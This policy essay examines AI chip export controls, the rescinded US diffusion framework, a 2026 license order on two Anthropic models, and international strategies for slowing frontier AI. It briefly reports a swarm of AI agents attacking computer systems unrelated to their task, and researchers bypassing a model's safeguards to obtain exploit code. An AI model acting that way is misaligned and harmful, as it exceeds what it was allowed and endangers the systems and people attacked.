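To win approval, an operator had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to screen staff for ties to Chinese military or intelligence services and stop relying on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment.

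Operators had to report twice a year how many advanced chips they had at each site. Companies seeking approval for a single country also had to explain how they would show that the chips had stayed there, for example by timing how long the chips took to reply to nearby servers. The US government would have learned much more from these reports about foreign data centers, but only about those whose owners wanted approval.

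The framework was also the first American rule to restrict exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that it covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sending these weights abroad required a license, which officials would normally refuse for users based outside the top tier. The rule also applied to weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on American-controlled chips.

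The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than developers would need to match the best open-weight model, so stronger open-weight models raised the threshold for closed ones. By 2026 it would not have covered most of Anthropic's new models, which took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

### The withdrawal and the Gulf deals

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the framework. The Commerce Department cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with other countries. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that officials were told not to enforce the framework and that the department promised a formal notice and a replacement. No replacement framework followed,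 and in June 2026 Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the old rule as subject to a "non-enforcement policy".

Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the withdrawal opened the way for AI projects in countries that the rule would have limited. That same week in Abu Dhabi, Trump announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The United Arab Emirates promised to tighten its protections against chip diversion and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. American companies would run much of the campus. The Emirates could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which only a fifth would go to G42, the Emirati company building the site.

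In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. It made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not specify in the announcement. If each of these chips has the processing power of two and a half H100s, each company could buy the equivalent of 87,500 H100s. That is more than the framework's basic allowance for a country over three years, though well below the 320,000 that a single approved company could have had by 2027.

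The Gulf deals therefore weren't necessarily more generous than the framework. The bigger difference is that Washington published the framework's security terms in advance for every applicant, but negotiated the Gulf terms one deal at a time and combined them with demands for investment. The announced Gulf terms did not limit which models the buyers could train.

### Security terms without agreement about AI

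Access to American chips had secured some cooperation before the framework existed. G42 began removing Huawei equipment and said it had sold its investments in China, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. The prospect of American technology was enough to make an important buyer change its suppliers.

It is much less clear that countries would accept limits on AI development in exchange for chips. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) argued that an international system of compute rules would need foreign governments and companies to endorse it. They named Saudi Arabia and the Emirates among the newer AI powers that might reject an American-led system if it restricted their own industries. Both countries accepted American terms in 2025, but those terms helped them build an AI industry. Hiring guards and giving up Chinese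 equipment is a small concession for tens of thousands of accelerators, whereas a ban on training large models would remove one of the main reasons to buy them.

A buyer can accept the security terms without believing that AI is dangerous. That may be enough to protect the hardware, since a guarded data center is harder to rob whatever its owner thinks. But a buyer who sees no danger will look for ways around a limit on training. The seller's leverage also weakens once the chips arrive. The framework's penalties were mainly the loss of approved status and of future chips, which deter violations only while the buyer still wants more chips.

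The framework caused resentment before any of its caps took effect. On the day the framework came out, the European Commission objected that it would limit some EU members but not others. France's AI Commission, quoted by Bernabei and colleagues, had already complained that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would reinforce American dominance by "slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities". Because the US government withdrew the framework so early, nobody can measure how many buyers it would have driven to other suppliers. Those buyers would have had few alternatives, since Huawei couldn't meet demand even in China.

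### No limits on the holder's own laboratories

The framework's restrictions on training applied outside the top tier and did not limit what a company could train in the United States. Middle-tier countries would therefore have accepted limits on frontier training that the United States had not imposed on itself. The White House listed "keeping frontier training at home" among the rule's benefits. The rule let foreign customers keep renting chips to run models unless the United States restricted its own data centers in the same way.

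Export law lets the government control what an American company sends abroad or shares with foreigners, but not what it does at home with American staff. Biden's 2023 executive order had at least required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it a week after the framework came out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves the government to stretch export controls and similar powers case by case.

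### Small models on the battlefield

Compute rules also miss weapons that need little compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) rejects the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute its developers used. It cites the Ukrainian military's use of models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and other devices that is roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Another example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training models to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

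Gupta and Reddie also blame the framework's quick end on its reliance on compute. Washington never defined the "weaponization" it wanted to prevent, so opponents could treat the rule as a business dispute without having to show that withdrawing it was safe. Gupta and Reddie would call an AI system of any size weaponized if someone deliberately uses it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it is already capable of this. Independent evaluators would keep testing for such abilities, for example by checking whether a model can design a new toxic molecule and a workable way to make it, rather than merely describe a nerve agent. If a dangerous task turned out to need only mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would tighten its limits.

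The argument is convincing for target recognition. No cap on data-center chips would stop an army from putting a small model in a drone. The Ukrainian example is stronger evidence than Zhousidun, a dataset that shows what somebody wanted to build but not whether it works in combat. But better tests wouldn't solve the problem. If a Jetson is enough for target recognition, a hardware limit strict enough to prevent it would have to cover ordinary electronics.

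The argument is weaker for hacking, because the most capable general models are also the most dangerous there. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of British and American government tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 41 recent vulnerabilities in browser software, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 succeeded once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have got the same results. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Still, keeping a rival's general models behind would reduce the danger from hacking, though it would do nothing about drones.

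The political half of the argument has counterexamples. The ban on selling EUV machines to China has lasted seven years without a definition of weaponization. Nuclear suppliers waived their rules for India even though the harm was clear. A clear definition might have made the framework harder to attack, but it probably wouldn't have saved it from a new administration that thought it was bad for business.

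### A license for the model itself

In June 2026 the US government extended its restrictions beyond chips to two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for cyber defense. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Reuters, which saw his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use them.

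Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic said that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

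A second letter on June 26 let approved organizations use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, so officials could test them before release.

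The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown found no earlier case of the department treating an AI model itself, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had also long held that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

For 18 days the letter restricted an American laboratory's products at home as well as abroad, which the framework had never tried to do. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners, and the company remained free to train new models. The letter worked because Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on computers it controls, not because of the chip chokepoint. The letter could not have recalled an open-weight model.

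The letter was closer than the framework to what Gupta and Reddie recommend, because it was based on something a model had done rather than on training compute. It still led to a dispute over whether the danger was real, since nobody had agreed on a test in advance. That supports their call for independent evaluation, but also shows that rules based on capability can be as unstable as rules based on compute.

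The government has since relied more on voluntary arrangements. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. In August, officials showed companies a plan for voluntary government reviews of frontier models. The plan exempted open-weight models, but Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials were considering including them.

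Foreign governments noticed how quickly they could lose access. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says some countries may turn to Chinese AI instead. A government that dislikes American terms can download a Chinese model the same day, but it would wait years for a Chinese chip supplier able to replace Nvidia.

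## Strategies that rely on a temporary lead in AI hardware

The United States and its allies won't keep their lead in AI hardware forever, so what they do while they have it matters a great deal. Some strategists want democracies to stay ahead and negotiate from strength. Others expect the great powers to deter one another, and would use chip controls mainly against terrorists and small hostile states. A third group would start a verified international agreement while only a few companies can make AI chips.

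### Staying ahead while slowing down

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies already had a substantial lead in compute and mainly needed to avoid squandering it. By September its chief executive, Amodei, had become convinced that developers also had to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

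In the first step of Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would get the same kind of access as a company's employees and could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help, because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic has committed to the first step and begun working with evaluators.

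In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. The plan offers China no chips, so China's reason for accepting limits would have to be fear of the technology or a desire for the United States to slow down too. The controls would delay China but give the United States little bargaining power.

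Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He says a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Safety researchers can now learn about it from today's models, so they could make good use of the time. A slowdown would help only if the lead lasts throughout it and companies spend the time on safety.

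*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a more aggressive version, based partly on Amodei's earlier writing. In its "US National Project" scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to take control of AI development worldwide. The government would have to stay ahead, avoid war, keep control of its own systems and prevent abuses of power at home. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and loss of control as high. These ratings are their own judgments, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors a halt. Their scenario does not include the slowdown that Amodei now proposes.

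### Deterrence between great powers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that rivals would let any state win such a race. They expect that a state about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would try to sabotage the project first. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

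Sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering with a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, and then to missile strikes. Burying the data center would offer little protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could interfere before it was finished. To reduce the risk of a wider war, governments would make clear what they would respond to and how, build data centers far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

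Chip controls matter more for the other half of the strategy, keeping advanced AI from terrorists and small pariah states. Sellers would need a license for every high-end chip, and owners would report each resale or move. Officials would visit data centers and confirm the destruction of obsolete chips. Updated firmware could disable a chip that left its authorized location. Hendrycks and colleagues want China to guard its own chips too, much as the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. This part of the strategy needs cooperation from every country that makes or holds many advanced chips, but it doesn't depend on an American lead over China.

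Deterrence works only while dangerous projects are easy to find and hard to protect. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing models, yet weak enough to let rival governments monitor and sabotage each other's projects. A project that could spread its training across many small data centers would be hard to monitor.

Hendrycks and colleagues justify chip controls partly by citing a correlation of more than 95 percent between training compute and scores on standard benchmarks. The correlation supports the claim that the strongest models need a lot of compute. It is weaker evidence that chip controls would keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, because the compute needed for any one such ability keeps falling.

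### Chips in return for inspections

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would use chips as a bargaining tool. An international AI agency would set safeguards for frontier training and monitor compliance. Countries could import large numbers of the best chips only if the agency found that they complied.

Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

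1. Chipmakers give each advanced chip a unique ID and report its sale to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers record who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check random samples.
3. New chips include security features, such as location verification or a requirement for several parties to approve a large training run.
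4. Exporting countries withhold chips from states that don't accept the agency's safeguards.

Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part at first. As members, they could not use their own chips for excessively risky training, a limit that the Biden administration's framework did not impose on American companies.

The agreement relies on chips becoming outdated too quickly to stockpile. Belfield also assumes that larger training runs will keep producing better models, and says the proposal would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.

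Belfield accepts that excluded countries would have reason to smuggle chips or develop their own, that the arrangement could look as unequal as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that China might find it hostile. But existing controls already create most of these problems and, unlike the agreement, give China no way to regain access. Belfield expects building such institutions could take years or decades.

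### A verified halt

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would rule out even a training run of that size.

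The coalition would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. It would then move every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s into a monitored facility and track new chips from the factory. People could keep using existing models. Members would sanction violators, and could disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions failed.

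The permitted cluster size fits the thresholds fairly well today. At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. But if algorithms improved sixfold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take only 2.8 × 10²² after two years, and the same cluster could train it in 50 days. Even if algorithms improved only threefold a year, the cluster could train it in about 200 days.

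This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more capable general AI. They think inspectors could verify compliance by interviewing researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips, and it would become even harder if AI systems did the research.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead and that the political will for it doesn't exist. They suggest starting with transparency measures. They also chose to keep the world's AI chips rather than destroy them. This would preserve useful services, but a state that left the agreement could resume training quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if it had no chips or chip factories.

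### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

In "The Closing Window", Barnett examines whether governments could still halt AI later if they decided the danger was too great, without asking them to halt it now. Barnett uses MIRI's proposed regime as the model, which includes training limits, monitored data centers, chip tracking, research restrictions and international inspections. The paper lists 15 ways this regime could become impractical.

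| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tampering with monitoring devices |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; new AI methods, including longer "thinking" by finished models | Training across many small clusters; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself without human help | None | None |
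| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Governments have some remedies for hardware failures. If nobody trusted the monitoring devices, for instance, states could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, though they would lose the services those chips provided. Training across many small clusters would be harder to deal with. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled operator might disguise that traffic.

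Barnett considers five of the 15 developments almost impossible to reverse, and none of the five concerns who owns or makes the chips. Nobody can make people forget a better algorithm or prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Reversible failures can also have permanent results. Barnett lists eight developments that could lead directly to someone building a catastrophically dangerous model, including a refusal to allow inspections. A government that refused inspections could allow them a year later, but a model built in the meantime would still exist.

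Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a more dangerous successor. Amodei's account of AI speeding up its own development therefore suggests that one of the points of no return may be close. Because nobody knows exactly where these points lie, Barnett concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty would support acting early at almost any date, so the case for early action depends on the measures having few drawbacks.

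Several of them are. Barnett would have governments do the following:

- Track existing chips, require location verification on new ones, and encourage small customers to rent compute from large data centers instead of buying chips.
- Keep the chip supply chain concentrated in countries likely to accept inspections.
- Fund devices that can tell whether a chip is training a model or running one, and that can withstand attacks by a state.
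- Require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware, and protect whistleblowers.
- Exchange information with China about large data centers and the capabilities of each side's models.

Keeping the supply chain concentrated is the riskiest of these strategies, because an earthquake or war in Taiwan could stop production. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want more chip factories in the United States. Building them is compatible with a concentrated supply chain if TSMC and a few other known companies own the new factories and admit inspectors, but each additional chipmaking country would make tracking harder.

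### The time needed and the time available

China is expected to need a decade to make chips commercially with its own EUV machines, and none of these strategies can rely on a lead longer than that. Until then, China will be limited in how many advanced chips it can produce, but a Chinese developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's best models in about 11 months. Political support could end even sooner, since the US government reversed its H20 policy within three months.

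The capability lag limits how far the leader can slow down alone. Suppose an American company would reach some dangerous capability two years from now and a Chinese company would reach it 11 months later. The American company can delay reaching it by at most 11 months before its rival gets there first, whether it stops for 11 months or works at half speed for 22. A two-year delay would require roughly a hundredfold lead in compute. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would give only about six months.

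The lead is therefore barely long enough for a one-year slowdown, Amodei's lower figure, and too short for a two-year slowdown unless China slows down as well. The estimate could be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from if American companies released new models more slowly.

| Strategy | Time needed | Tightest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's slowdown | One to two years | Capability lag of about a year |
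| Deterrence between great powers | Until they agree on verification | How long dangerous training needs large, visible data centers |
| Keeping chips from rogue actors | As long as the capability is dangerous | Algorithmic efficiency, probably within a few years |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Years or decades | Political unity among the exporting countries |
| MIRI's halt | Possibly decades | Political will before someone builds a dangerous model |

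The Secure Chips Agreement could barely fit into the decade-long lithography lead, and the exporting countries would have to support it through several changes of government. They have sustained a ban on EUV sales to China for seven years, but they have never sustained a policy that also restricts their own AI companies.

MIRI's proposed halt depends on the hardware lead mainly at the beginning. After it took effect, research restrictions would slow efficiency gains, and China would open its factories to inspection, so its progress in chipmaking would matter less. The difficulty is getting both governments to agree in time. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act if they understand the danger, but leaders could understand it and still disagree about how likely it is.

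### How the weaker side might respond

A chip ban gives the excluded country a reason to build substitutes, as Huawei's spending after 2022 shows. Chatham House predicts that developers will get around any single point of control, and recommends adding limits on training compute, on what users may ask of a model and on who may use frontier models through the cloud. These limits would help against foreign customers of American companies, but not against a Chinese model running on Chinese chips.

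Belfield replies that the incentive to build substitutes already exists, while domestic supply chains are still years or decades away. Offering chips in return for safeguards might even weaken that incentive if buyers believed the supply would continue. After several American policy reversals, China has little reason to believe it would. Denying chips therefore gradually erodes the lead, and American unreliability makes it harder to trade what remains of the lead for concessions.

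A state that expects to lose could also attack. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and objects that Amodei never explains how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so fear of a rival's breakthrough doesn't always lead to a strike. Amodei's slowdown could reduce China's fear, but only if China could verify it. Evaluators inside American companies wouldn't be enough unless China trusted their reports.

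Inspections could also rely on hardware that neither side has to take on faith. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe security processors that would monitor or restrict what an AI chip does. Each bloc could make its own version to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors would watch production and take a random sample of finished devices apart. If they sampled a share p, their chance of catching at least one of n tampered devices would be:

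chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors sample one device in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one tampered device when there are 1,000, and a 95 percent chance when there are 3,000. They would therefore probably notice cheating on the scale of a frontier training run, provided their inspections could reveal the tampering. If only a few devices were tampered with, inspectors would usually miss them, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one might be enough to steal a model.

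Such processors could help China trust what the chips were doing. They couldn't guarantee that the United States would keep selling chips, and a hidden flaw could let a foreign government restrict the chips. China's complaints about possible tracking features in the H20 suggest that it would take this risk seriously.

### Whether the leader would stop

The country in the lead may prefer to use its advantage. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supported Amodei's call for export controls in January 2026 but criticized him for treating the situation as a contest and committing himself to the race. Amodei has since proposed a slowdown, and Anthropic has accepted outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. This is some evidence that a leader will accept limits, although evaluators don't by themselves slow a company down.

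An analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's position on a pause as conditional, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, so both the United States and China would have to take part.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of sabotage, rather than goodwill, to restrain the leader. This threat could work against one conspicuous project to build superintelligence. It is less convincing against gradual improvement at several companies, where no single step may seem worth an attack on another nuclear power.

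### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing and that the Nvidia chips Washington had licensed for China were still not shipping four months later.

Trump and Xi's September summit in Washington produced a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents but no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. China, the weaker side in AI hardware, was asking for limits that the United States didn't want. Its motive might be real concern or a wish to hold back the leader, and either would give the two countries something to negotiate about.

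Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest account of the agreement, saying that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule doesn't limit how capable either country makes its models.

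The United States restricted China's use of rented chips three days before the meeting. Bessent said afterward that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. He also called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, which suggests that the administration intends to keep the lead rather than trade it for restraint. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

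China agreed to the incident channel and the rule on military decisions without getting better chips in return. Both governments benefit from avoiding an accident, which probably explains these agreements better than American control of chips does. Each side would give up much more by limiting training, so China might well demand chips in exchange. Neither government has announced an offer to trade chips for such limits.
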